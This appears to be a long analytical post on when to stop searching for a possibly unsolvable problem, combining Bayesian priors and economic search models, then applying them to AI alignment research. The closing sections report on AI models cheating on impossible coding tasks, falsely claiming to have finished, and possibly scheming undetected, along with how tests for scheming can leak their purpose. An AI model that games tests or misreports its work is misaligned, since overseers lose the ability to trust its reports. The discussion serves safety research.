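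Doubt about solvability has no such limit. With four steps left, someone who is 87% sure that the problem has no solution puts the chance of success in the next doubling at 1%, the bottom of Kwa's range. If she is 98.7% sure, she puts it at 0.1%. The estimate stays within the range under ordinary doubt, but can fall arbitrarily far below it when someone is nearly certain that the problem is impossible.

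One reader asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion. He replied that he had assumed only that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, and that the conclusion followed. But logarithmic returns alone imply only that successive doublings of work on one problem are about equally good. They don't limit how much tractability can differ between problems. The lower limit on tractability comes from Kwa's judgement about what a thousand times the resources would achieve, and he makes that judgement only for problems that can be solved in theory. When a problem's solvability is in dispute, his argument therefore assumes an answer to the main question.

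Other replies concern what people know about a particular problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but everybody could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't vaccinate the world, though raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. In the model, the smaller sums were below the lower bound a, where the hazard is zero.

The replies also include a dispute about a high-school student who has spent 100 hours failing to solve a mathematics problem. One side held that her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably above 1%, since she might find a trick. The other held that it could easily be lower if she had tried every method she knew and couldn't learn new ones. Both can be right, because 100 failed hours don't by themselves justify a chance below 1% under a wide log-uniform prior, but a student who has run out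 of methods will mostly repeat what she has already tried.

Another reader objected that people may neglect a problem because they see no way to make progress on it. He had looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisations that could use the money. His objection weakens the earlier comparison between a problem with 100 researcher-years behind it and one with 10,000, because the neglected problem's 29-fold advantage holds only if people had overlooked it. A funder should at least ask the people who could have worked on it why they didn't.

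### What if someone else would have solved it anyway?

Multiplying the hazard by the full value of a solution assumes that nobody would ever find it without the extra work. Usually, other people would keep working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that solvable research problems will probably be solved eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward.

Suppose the field with 10,000 researcher-years behind it employs 500 people this year and grows by 5% a year. One extra researcher-year now puts the field 1/500 of a year, or about 18 hours, ahead. In fifty years the field will employ about 5,700 people, and that lead will have shrunk to an hour and a half. If the solution arrives then, the extra researcher-year will have given the world an additional hour and a half of its benefits.

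To find the total value, one multiplies the lead in each future year by the chance that the solution arrives in that year, and adds up the results. Let B be the yearly benefit of a solution and f the yearly growth rate of the field. Cotton-Barratt assumes that B keeps the same present value whenever the solution arrives. Each year adds the same percentage to total effort, so under a log-uniform prior each year has the same chance of success, as seen from today. The leads shrink by a fraction f each year and add up to about 1/f times the first one. The value of an extra researcher-year is then approximately

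h(z) · B / f.

An extra researcher-year is therefore worth as much as if a solution brought benefits for 1/f years, however long the benefits really last. With 5% growth, that is 20 years. After 10,000 failed researcher-years, the next one is worthwhile if a solution would bring annual benefits worth more than about 6,900 researcher-years. If the problem were certain to have a solution, this threshold would be 4,600. Doubt still raises the threshold by a factor of 1.5, because the value of the extra researcher-year is still multiplied by the probability that the problem is solvable.

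Cotton-Barratt supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research and that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, his formula gives a benefit of $22 for each extra dollar. If the chance is 10%, the benefit is about $4, which still looks like a good investment. He offers these figures as a rough illustration and asks for better-researched ones. The return is large mainly because the assumed yearly benefit is 200 times the yearly spending.

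Extra work on a solvable problem also saves work later. If solving the problem takes a fixed amount of work, a researcher-year added now replaces one that somebody would otherwise have spent just before the solution, freeing that person to do something else. Cotton-Barratt thinks this saving will rarely change the estimated value of extra research by more than a factor of two. An unsolvable problem has no final year of work to save, so an extra researcher-year doesn't reduce later work.

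The calculation changes when people need the solution by a fixed date, an exception Cotton-Barratt raised in a comment on finm's post. Solving the problem a few hours earlier then helps only if the solution would otherwise have come just after the deadline, so what matters is the total effort by that date. Suppose 1,000 people will work on the problem for the next twenty years, taking the total from 10,000 to 30,000 researcher-years. An extra researcher-year today raises the final total to 30,001. The chance that the problem is solved by the deadline only because of that extra year is about 2.4 in a million, a third of today's hazard. The other two thirds covers cases in which the field would have found the solution in time anyway.

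### What is it worth to learn that there is no solution?

Research on an unsolvable problem can still be valuable if it shows people that they should do something else. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that the working computers in a network will ever agree on a common value if messages can take any length of time to arrive and even one computer may fail. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

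*A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) reviews the field's impossibility results, including proofs that a task can't be done within given resource limits. Lynch also asks what good these results are, and the blog post *What good are impossibility results* reproduces her answer. Their most obvious use is to show people when to stop looking for a method or trying to improve one. But she thought most developers would keep trying even after seeing a proof, because their goals are flexible. She says they might settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability" (a passage also quoted in *Impossibility proofs*). The proof would then have made them state more clearly what their system achieves.

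We can estimate the value of such a proof using the earlier example, in which a problem starts with a 70% chance of being solvable, 20% of being provably impossible and 10% of being ill-posed. Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years looking for a solution and 100 looking for an impossibility proof, without finding either. The chance that the problem is provably impossible is now 25%. If proofs are as hard to find as solutions, the next researcher-year spent looking for a proof has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of finding one. The next researcher-year spent looking for a solution has about a 1 in 158,000 chance.

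Suppose also that the field will spend another 10,000 researcher-years on the problem unless someone solves it or proves it impossible. A proof of impossibility today would save all of that work. Since a researcher-year spent looking for a proof has a 1 in 5,500 chance of finding one, it saves about 1.8 researcher-years on average, even before counting any benefit from a solution. Because the problem may be unsolvable, searching for a proof saves more work on average than it takes.

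This estimate is generous in two ways. If other people would find the proof later anyway, finding it now saves only the work that would be done before then. And if Lynch is right that most people respond by changing their goal, much of the old work will continue in another form. If only half of the planned work stopped, the saving would be 0.9 researcher-years, slightly less than the search for the proof would take.

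Ordinary failed attempts are a much worse way to learn that a problem is unsolvable. In the running example, after 10,000 researcher-years, one more failed year raises the probability of unsolvability by 2.4 parts in a million. Information is worth paying for only if it might change what someone does, and no funder will change her plans over so small a shift. An attempt that fails for a reason the researchers can state may be worth much more, because that reason might apply to every other attempt.

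## When should a search that may be hopeless stop?

Work on a problem should continue as long as the hazard multiplied by the value of a solution exceeds the cost of the next unit of effort. Suppose a solution is worth V researcher-years of other work. The search should then stop once the next researcher-year has less than a 1-in-V chance of success. Setting the hazard formula equal to 1/V and rearranging gives the stopping point z:

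z · [q · L/(1 − q) + ln(b/z)] = V.

In the running example, the range runs from 1 researcher-year to 100 million, so L is about 18.4. Suppose a solution is worth a million researcher-years and q is 20%. The first term in the brackets is then 4.6. After 80,000 failed researcher-years, the second term is 7.1 and the left side is about 939,000, which is less than a million, so work should continue. After 86,000, the left side is about 1,003,000, so the search should have stopped shortly before then.

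| Chance of unsolvability before any work (q) | Stop after (researcher-years) | Chance of a solution by then, seen from the start | Chance of unsolvability when work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 155,000 | 65% | 0% |
| 20% | 86,000 | 49% | 39% |
| 50% | 38,000 | 29% | 70% |
| 90% | 5,700 | 5% | 94% |

Giving up on a problem doesn't imply that it is hopeless. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a problem has no solution should stop while she still thinks it probably has one. Even someone who is certain that a solution exists should stop after 155,000 researcher-years, because finding it would probably cost more than it is worth.

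The rule is based only on the next unit of effort, which is safe unless the hazard later rises, as it does when q is zero. In that case, one should also check whether the solution is worth the effort of searching until it is found. After 155,000 failed researcher-years, finding it would take about another 15 million researcher-years on average, for a prize worth one million.

An error in V usually matters more than an error in q. If a solution is worth ten million researcher-years instead of one million, the stopping point for a q of 20% moves from 86,000 researcher-years to about 1.1 million. Making research ten times cheaper has the same effect, so a field that was right to stop may later be right to resume. If each researcher-year also yields other knowledge worth a fifth of its cost, the original stopping point rises from 86,000 to about 109,000 researcher-years.

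### Projects that are either good or bad

Economists usually model this decision as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The player doesn't know whether a machine ever pays out and can learn only by paying to play. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) applies this model to a research project that is either good or bad. A good project has a constant hazard λ of succeeding, and a bad one never succeeds.

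Let p be the current probability that the project is good. Over a short stretch of work dz, a good project stays unfinished with probability 1 − λ·dz, and a bad one is certain to. By Bayes' rule, failure changes p to

p · (1 − λ·dz) / (1 − p·λ·dz),

which means that p falls at the rate λ · p · (1 − p). It falls fastest at one half and barely moves when the searcher is nearly sure either way. Over a longer stretch z, failure multiplies the odds that the project is good by e^(−λz).

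Let R be the value of success and c the average cost of finishing a good project. The next unit of work has a chance p·λ of success and costs c·λ, so work should stop when p falls to c/R. Starting from p₀, total effort at that point is

(1/λ) · ln[ p₀/(1 − p₀) · (R − c)/c ].

This is finite if p₀ is below 1. A searcher who is certain the project is good never stops, provided it was worth starting.

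The earlier comparison of priors used a constant hazard of about 0.00007, at which a good project takes about 14,400 researcher-years on average to succeed. If success is worth a million, the cut-off for stopping is a 1.4% belief that the project is good. Someone who starts at 80% reaches that cut-off after about 81,000 researcher-years without success.

That is close to the 86,000 under the log-uniform prior, but the two searchers stop for different reasons. The bandit searcher stops because she has become almost certain that the problem is unsolvable. At the start, her chance of abandoning a solvable problem was only 0.3%. The log-uniform searcher's chance was 31%, which she accepts because most of the solutions she would miss would take more effort to find than they are worth.

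The two searchers also respond differently to a bigger prize. If a solution is worth ten times as much, the bandit searcher continues for only about 33,000 more researcher-years, because failure soon pushes her belief below the new cut-off, while the log-uniform searcher continues for another million. A funder deciding when to stop therefore needs to ask whether anyone knows how quickly the problem would be solved if it had a solution.

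### Who pays and who benefits

The cut-off of c/R is right for someone who pays for the work and gets all the benefits. Bergemann and Hege also consider a researcher who needs an investor's money and could spend it on herself. If the project succeeds, the funding ends, so she has a reason to prolong the search.

To keep her working, the investor must leave her a share of the proceeds worth at least as much as the money she could divert. The expected return must therefore cover the cost twice, once to repay the investor and once to pay her. If the investor can see what she does but can't enforce the agreement, funding ends by the time the belief has fallen to 2c/R, twice the efficient cut-off. In the example, the belief reaches that level after about 71,000 researcher-years, compared with 81,000 for the efficient cut-off. Until then, the investor releases money more and more slowly to make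 delay less attractive to her.

Searchers may also stop too early because they can learn from one another's results without searching themselves. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities that can each use an established drug or try a new one. The new drug either works better or doesn't work at all. Each authority sees the others' results, so the first success anywhere proves to all of them that the new drug works.

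With N authorities acting together, the belief at which they should give up on the new drug is

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where s is the yearly benefit of the old drug, g the yearly benefit of the new one if it works, and μ the discount rate divided by the rate at which a working drug produces successes. Suppose s is 1, g is 2 and μ is 1. A single authority should give up when its belief falls to one third, and ten cooperating authorities should continue until it falls to one twelfth. A group can justify more trials because all its members benefit from a success.

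If each authority considers only its own benefit, however, and all ten follow the same strategy, they give up when the probability that the drug works falls to one third, just as each would alone. Starting from even odds, they would miss an effective drug half the time, compared with one time in eleven if they cooperated. A research field could abandon problems too early for the same reason if each laboratory counts only its own benefit from a solution.

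### A search that never ends

In a bandit model, the searcher keeps testing the same project, so each failure makes the next test less promising, and the searcher should eventually stop. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2025) consider a researcher who tries something different each time, and conclude that the search, once started, should continue until it succeeds.

They introduce their model with malaria. In 1880, Alphonse Laveran found that a parasite causes the disease, but nobody knew how it passed from one person to another. Researchers could look for the parasite in soil, water or various animals. Examining soil samples was cheaper than dissecting animals. Failure to find the parasite in soil might mean that the available methods couldn't detect it anywhere. But if the methods worked and the parasite lived in only one of these places, the failure made each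 of the others more likely. In 1897, Ronald Ross showed that mosquitoes carry the parasite.

In the model, the possible projects lie on a line from 0 to 1. The cost of testing project j, c(j), rises along the line and grows without limit as j approaches 1. With probability p, exactly one project works. It is worth v and is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line. Otherwise, no project works. In each period, the researcher chooses a batch of projects, pays to test them all and then learns whether one has succeeded. She prefers earlier gains to later ones.

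Benkert and Letina prove that if it is worth starting such a search, the researcher should never stop until she succeeds. Their proof has four steps:

1. She should test cheaper projects before more expensive ones. Swapping an expensive batch for an equally large cheap one leaves her chances and her beliefs unchanged, while lowering or postponing the cost.
2. She should never pause and then resume, because a search worth resuming is worth resuming sooner. She must therefore never start, stop for good after some last batch, or continue until she succeeds.
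3. Suppose there is a last batch. She should extend it until the most expensive project in it only just breaks even. She can't have tested everything, because the final projects cost too much.
4. If that batch fails, every untested project becomes more likely to be the one that works. The next project costs almost the same as the one that just broke even, so it is now worth testing, and the supposed last batch can't have been the last.

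If no project works, the search therefore goes on forever, which has a probability of at least 1 − p.

The fourth step depends on failure raising the chance that each remaining project will succeed, as an empty drawer does in the desk puzzle. Benkert and Letina contrast this with Martin Weitzman's 1979 model of search, in which a searcher who opens one box learns nothing about the others and stops once she has opened the promising ones. So whether to continue or stop depends largely on what a failed attempt reveals about the untried ones.

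### How much work does an endless search involve?

An endless search can still be small. The chance that testing everything up to l brings no success is 1 − p·l. After such a failure, the original chances are divided by this number, so an untested project has an expected benefit of pv/(1 − p·l), on the same scale as c. A researcher who looks only one batch ahead tests projects until the cost reaches this benefit.

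Suppose v is $4 million and p is one half. Testing the cheapest hundredth of the projects costs about $10,000, and costs rise in proportion to 1/(1 − j).

| Batch | Share of all projects tested | Cost | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | $693,000 | $307,000 |
| Second | 1/8 | $288,000 | $46,000 |
| Third | 1/32 | $87,000 | $3,900 |
| Fourth | 1/128 | $23,000 | $270 |

Each batch is a quarter of the size of the one before. Together they approach two thirds of the line, the point where

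c(l) = pv/(1 − p·l).

She never spends more than about $1.1 million, however long she continues. A researcher who plans further ahead might choose different batches, but she wouldn't go past two thirds either, because every project beyond that point costs more than its expected benefit, even after all the cheaper ones have failed.

As with the desk, the researcher's two hopes move in opposite directions. The probability that any project works falls from 50% to 33% after the first batch, and then towards 25%. Meanwhile, the chance that a particular untested hundredth contains the answer rises from 0.5% to 0.67%, and then towards 0.75%. This rising chance is a reason to keep searching, but rising costs limit how long the search should continue.

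The search has no final batch because she pays for each batch before seeing any of its results. If she could test projects one at a time, she would stop at two thirds, the same point the hazard rule gives. A small fixed expense also ends the search. If keeping the laboratory open costs $5,000 per batch, the third batch isn't worth running.

In both the bandit model and the endless search, a rational searcher therefore does only a limited amount of work. She reaches that limit in the bandit model but only approaches it in the endless search.

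### From projects to orders of magnitude

Benkert and Letina's model translates closely into the mixture prior. If j is the share of the difficulty range already covered on a logarithmic scale, and p is 1 − q, then a solution is equally likely to lie at any value of j. The effort required per unit of additional share is L · z, which rises with z. Setting this equal to pv/(1 − p·j) gives the stopping equation at the start of this section. With a 20% chance of unsolvability and a prize of a million researcher-years, both the model and the equation put the stopping point at 86,000 researcher-years. A funder who pays for work in yearly batches could approach that total through ever smaller grants.

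A log-uniform prior with an upper bound breaks one of their assumptions, because the effort needed per expected solution no longer grows without limit. At the end of the running example's range, the hazard is about 1 in 460 million per researcher-year. If a solution is worth more than 460 million researcher-years, work should continue through the entire range and then stop, because the searcher will have ruled out every difficulty she thought possible. If it is worth less, the search stops being worthwhile before the end of the range, and the broken assumption makes no difference.

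A difference that matters more in practice is that Benkert and Letina's researcher can test many projects at once and in any order, including the expensive ones. In the threshold model, work adds up towards a single unknown total, so nobody can test whether 50 million researcher-years would be enough without first working through the earlier millions.

Their result also assumes that exactly one project can work and that a test never misses it. If a test can miss the right project, it makes sense to repeat earlier tests after some failures. If a hidden obstacle might block every approach of a certain kind, one failure can make similar approaches less promising.

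### Should a project have an alarm clock?

People often search for longer than seems optimal. According to Benkert and Letina, the decision theorists McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) proposed setting an "alarm clock" to end the search on time. In their model, a researcher can always drop an unresolved project and look for a new one.

*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, summarises the results. The best time to stop hardly depends on the project's chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. The researcher needs to know how quickly new projects come along and how quickly she usually completes a successful one. The faster she finds new projects, the sooner she should abandon an old one.

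A simplified version shows why the chance of success can matter so little. Suppose each new project has the same chance p of being good, good projects have a hazard λ per year, and finding a replacement takes s years on average. If the researcher wants as many successes per year as possible, she should abandon each project after T years, where

e^(λT) = 1 + λT + λs/(1 − p).

If a good project and the search for a replacement each take a year on average, a researcher should wait 1.15 years before giving up on her current project when each project has a 1% chance of success, 1.3 years when the chance is 30%, and 1.5 years when it is 50%. A low chance of success makes every replacement less attractive, as well as her current project. If finding a replacement takes only three months, her wait at a 10% chance of success falls from 1.2 years to eight months.

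This advice suits a company with a steady supply of similar ideas. It is harder to apply to a problem of unknown difficulty, because nobody knows how long success normally takes. The comparison is also less useful when people need a particular solution, such as a cure for a specific disease, and success on another project wouldn't replace it.

Benkert and Letina object that using an alarm clock to end a search may be short-sighted. An outsider sees a long run of failures and concludes that the researcher is stubborn, although she may have correctly learned from them that the remaining approaches are now more promising. They also think a choice between stopping and continuing is too simple, because she can continue with less effort. Judging whether a search has gone on too long therefore requires knowing how much effort she has put in at each stage.

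This is a good reason to continue a search that is winding down, but not to keep a full team at work indefinitely. In the numerical example, an alarm that ended the search after the second batch would cost the researcher only about $4,200 in expected gains, while the first batch alone has an expected gain of $307,000. A limit on total spending, set at the point where further tests stop being worthwhile, would cost her nothing.

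Benkert and Letina's objection also assumes that the researcher pays for her own search. In Bergemann and Hege's model, an investor pays, so the researcher has a reason to prolong the search, and the investor would gain from being able to commit to a final date. They find that a project is worth more when the investor can't see how the money is used. The investor then grows more pessimistic after every unsuccessful round, even if the researcher secretly did no work, so funding has to end after a finite time. The researcher knows this and therefore has less to gain from delay.

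Setting a limit in advance can also provide a commitment to stop. A funder could reduce the harm from stopping too soon by setting the limit in units of effort and agreeing beforehand which findings would justify an extension.

### When nobody reports dead ends

Deciding when to stop a search requires knowing what has already failed, but researchers often have reasons to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that compete on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable discovery or to a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safer line with a smaller prize. Discoveries are public, because a firm needs a patent to profit from them, but dead ends are private.

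A firm that finds a dead end switches to the safer line without telling its rival, which continues on the useless one. The firm strictly prefers to hide its failure if the safer line has any value at all, because it then has an advantage to protect.

The rival knows this and learns from the lack of news. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the risky line is good, and let λ be the rate at which the other firm reaches a result. If the line is good, the chance of hearing nothing for t years is e^(−λt). If it is bad, the other firm may also have found the dead end and not yet made a discovery on the safer line, so the chance is e^(−λt) · (1 + λt). Bayes' rule gives the probability that the line is still good:

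μ₀ / [1 + (1 − μ₀) · λt].

If the probability that a line is good starts at 80% and results come once a year on average, it falls to 67% after one year without news and 40% after five. In this model, good and bad lines take equally long to produce a result, so if both firms reported everything, the probability would stay at 80% for as long as there was no news.

Secrecy therefore wastes work in two ways. Firms continue on lines of research that their rivals know will fail, and the slower firm may abandon a good line because it suspects that its rival has hidden a failure there. In the model, firms that share their results never make the second mistake. Yet Keller and colleagues' health authorities share everything and still stop too early, because each prefers to let the others pay for the trials.

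Hidden failures also make it hard to correct for duplicated effort across a field, because outsiders can't tell how much the laboratories' work overlapped. And they can leave the field too hopeful if one laboratory has found an obstacle that would block all the others.

Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report dead ends. A third party would collect regular payments from two competing firms and reward whichever one reported a dead end, with the amounts set so that each firm gained by reporting immediately. Akcigit and Liu point out that some academic fields already reward such discoveries by publishing impossibility results.

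The scheme works in their model because a dead end is a definite event that a firm can recognise and disclose. Teams working on a problem of unknown difficulty can rarely report one. They may know only that a method hasn't worked yet, which is still useful if they also publish how much effort they put in and where the method failed.

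## What does the model say about alignment research?

Aligning an AI system means making it reliably act as the people responsible for it intend. Researchers disagree about how much work this will take and about whether it is possible at all for systems much more capable than people. The mixture prior's spread of difficulties and its chance q that no amount of work is enough therefore both matter here. But "the alignment problem" covers several problems, each with its own q.

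### Three problems with one name

The most modest version of the alignment problem is to find a method that makes today's models behave acceptably by some agreed standard. A more ambitious version is to find a method that works on systems far more capable than people. The most demanding version is to guarantee that such systems, and anything they later build or become, will stay safe forever.

A permanent guarantee would include a method for the first superhuman systems, so q for the guarantee can't be lower than q for those systems. Someone could consistently put q at 1% for today's models, 20% for superhuman ones and 90% for the permanent guarantee. A proof that no guarantee can last forever would leave open whether a method could work for a century. A well-behaved chatbot is only weak evidence about what would work on a superhuman system.

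People who disagree about whether alignment is solvable often have different versions of the problem in mind. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people can't fully control an AI system more intelligent than they are. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that artificial general intelligence couldn't stay safe in the long run, whatever its designers did at the start. Their claim is mainly about whether safety can be guaranteed permanently, while Yampolskiy's also covers the first superhuman systems.

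The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, is almost as pessimistic for a different reason. Its best-known authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think that people could align a superhuman system in principle but won't work out how before companies build one. A comment under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* quotes their colleague Rob Bensinger, who gave MIRI's view in 2022 as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". In the model, this view corresponds to a low q and a difficulty far beyond the effort available before the deadline. MIRI has since closed its technical research programme and turned to advocacy.

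*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, says that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. In its optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic didn't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

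Its researchers have since sounded more hopeful about some parts of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. MIRI could see no promising direction, but they can both be right if MIRI means a method for superhuman systems and Wen and colleagues mean research whose results they can measure today. By contrast, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved and reports minimal progress on training AI systems to do the kinds of research that people find hardest to check.

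Estimates of the risk of catastrophe can't substitute for q, the chance that no solution exists. Kwa wrote in 2022 that many alignment researchers put the existential risk from transformative AI at around 30%. That number also includes the chances that a solution comes too late or that developers ignore it, so someone could give that estimate while putting q near zero.

### How much work has failed so far?

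About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, going by the staff of known organisations. The number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If growth was steady and has continued, the cumulative effort by October 2026 is about 4,000 researcher-years.

The estimate of 4,000 researcher-years could be far too low, because many researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. At two of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026, only about 150 of 954 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. If effort is divided similarly, the total is closer to 25,000 researcher-years. On the other hand, much of this work concerns current models. Of the safety papers at the three main conferences since 2019, only about 7% were mainly about supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. If a tenth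 of the 4,000 researcher-years went to aligning superhuman systems, the relevant total is 400.

Other estimates are even lower. In 2022, a reader of Kwa's post guessed that 20 researchers working half-time for five years had spent 100,000 hours on alignment, or about 50 researcher-years, but also thought the field had grown a lot by then. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

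Errors in estimating past effort have a fairly small effect on the model's results. With the running example's prior (a 20% chance of unsolvability, and otherwise a difficulty between 1 and 100 million researcher-years), 50 failed researcher-years raise the chance of unsolvability to 24%, 400 raise it to 27%, 4,000 to 31% and 25,000 to 36%. A 500-fold difference in estimated effort therefore changes the result by only 12 percentage points.

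The starting value of q matters much more. The table uses 4,000 researcher-years and the same range of difficulties. Its last column assumes that total effort keeps growing by 21% a year, which would multiply it by 6.7 in ten years.

| Chance of unsolvability before any work (q) | Chance of unsolvability now | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
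| 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 19% |
| 5% | 9% | 6.2% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 4.7% | 13% |
| 50% | 65% | 2.4% | 7% |
| 80% | 88% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 95% | 97% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

At the current rate of growth, the next doubling would take about three and a half years.

The field's history so far multiplies the odds on unsolvability by only 1.8. An optimist who started at 5% is now at 9%, and a pessimist who started at 80% is now at 88%. The pessimist's odds are still 76 times the optimist's, as they were before the research began, so almost all of their disagreement comes from other arguments. The lack of a solution can't be the main reason for the pessimist's view, though the record doesn't refute that view either.

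An optimist who also expects the problem to be fairly easy should be more troubled by the lack of success so far. Suppose she starts with a 5% chance that the problem is unsolvable, but thinks that 100,000 researcher-years would certainly be enough if a solution exists. After 4,000 failed researcher-years, her 5% rises to 16%. She still gives the field an even chance of success within ten years, because her upper limit is only 25 times the effort already spent. By contrast, someone who starts at 20% and thinks that aligning a superhuman system would take between 1,000 and 100 million researcher-years, if it can be done, should rise only to 22%.

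All these figures rest on the assumption that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one. That is doubtful for superhuman systems, because the decisive test needs a system that doesn't exist yet. In Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, the field already has a solution but can't confirm it. If nobody could recognise a solution before such systems arrived, the record of failed attempts would be no evidence about whether one exists.

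### What if AI systems do most of the research?

AI systems could put much more effort into alignment research than people have so far. In the running example, automated research that raised the total from 10,000 to a million researcher-years would have a one-in-three chance of finding a solution. If it failed, the chance that the problem has no solution would rise from one third to one half.

The cost no longer looks absurd. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run. At 2,000 hours per researcher-year, the extra 990,000 researcher-years would cost about $8 billion with automated researchers and $300 billion with human ones. About 226,000 automated researchers running nonstop could do that much work in a year. The $4 excludes the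 cost of the computers they use for experiments, and the figures for automated researchers hold only if an hour of their work is worth an hour of a person's.

Agents of the same kind also tend to have the same ideas. When Chen and colleagues asked automated researchers to reduce sycophancy in models, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. If only one in a hundred of the extra researcher-years went to new approaches, the chance that the problem is unsolvable would rise from 33% to 35% instead of to 50%.

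It may be possible to get the agents to try more varied methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged new enough. The winning methods were more original than the human researchers' ideas and scored at least as well on the tests the agents were trying to improve on. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

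Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a false success than about wasted work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, and people deploy the new generation once the evidence suggests that it isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing its own goal). The plan could fail because nobody finds a method, and developers would then know that it had failed. It could also fail because the research looks convincing but contains an error that nobody notices.

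They expect such errors to be harder to spot in automated research than in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

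Even sound studies can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems work. Suppose each paper had an even chance of exposing a scheming system. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability that the system is scheming from 50% to 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten papers would then be reassuring whether or not the system was scheming, the probability falls only to 9%.

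In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments eventually forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they may discover a mistake only by deploying a dangerous system.

The threshold model does not include false solutions, but they are easy to add. Suppose that automated research raises total effort from 10,000 to a million researcher-years, that reviewers accept any true solution, and that if there is none, a false one has a 10% chance of getting past them. With q at 20%, an accepted solution has an 83% chance of being real. With q at 80%, the chance is 37%, because true solutions are rarer while false ones are no less common. If false solutions got through 30% of the time, these figures would be 63% and 16%.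 Anyone who thinks that alignment is probably unsolvable should therefore be much harder to persuade that someone has solved it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of how AI systems behave when given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can catch many such errors today, and both models have more capable successors. But the tests suggest that assigning many agents to an unsolvable problem could produce many claimed solutions, instead of failures that would give researchers evidence that the problem may have no solution.

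### Ten failures that machines could reduce

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence so far that automated research can succeed at part of alignment research. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and saw how the model scored on three to five standard tests. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

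The agents weren't allowed to use the tests' data or to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate model checked their code for violations. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the trained model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

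For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven kinds of misbehaviour the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so included some luck. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap and the human proposals an average of 20%, though the best human proposal closed much more than that.

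Whether this is a success in the model's sense depends on the threshold for a solution. The agents found ten solutions if a solution means a large, measurable reduction in a known kind of misbehaviour, but none if it means a perfect score. By the first standard, the difficulty was very low, since one full run on each of the ten takes at most 2,400 agent-hours, little more than one researcher-year. However, people had already done a lot of the work by building the tests.

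The version of the paper on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's own title limits this to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive further heavy training on other tasks.

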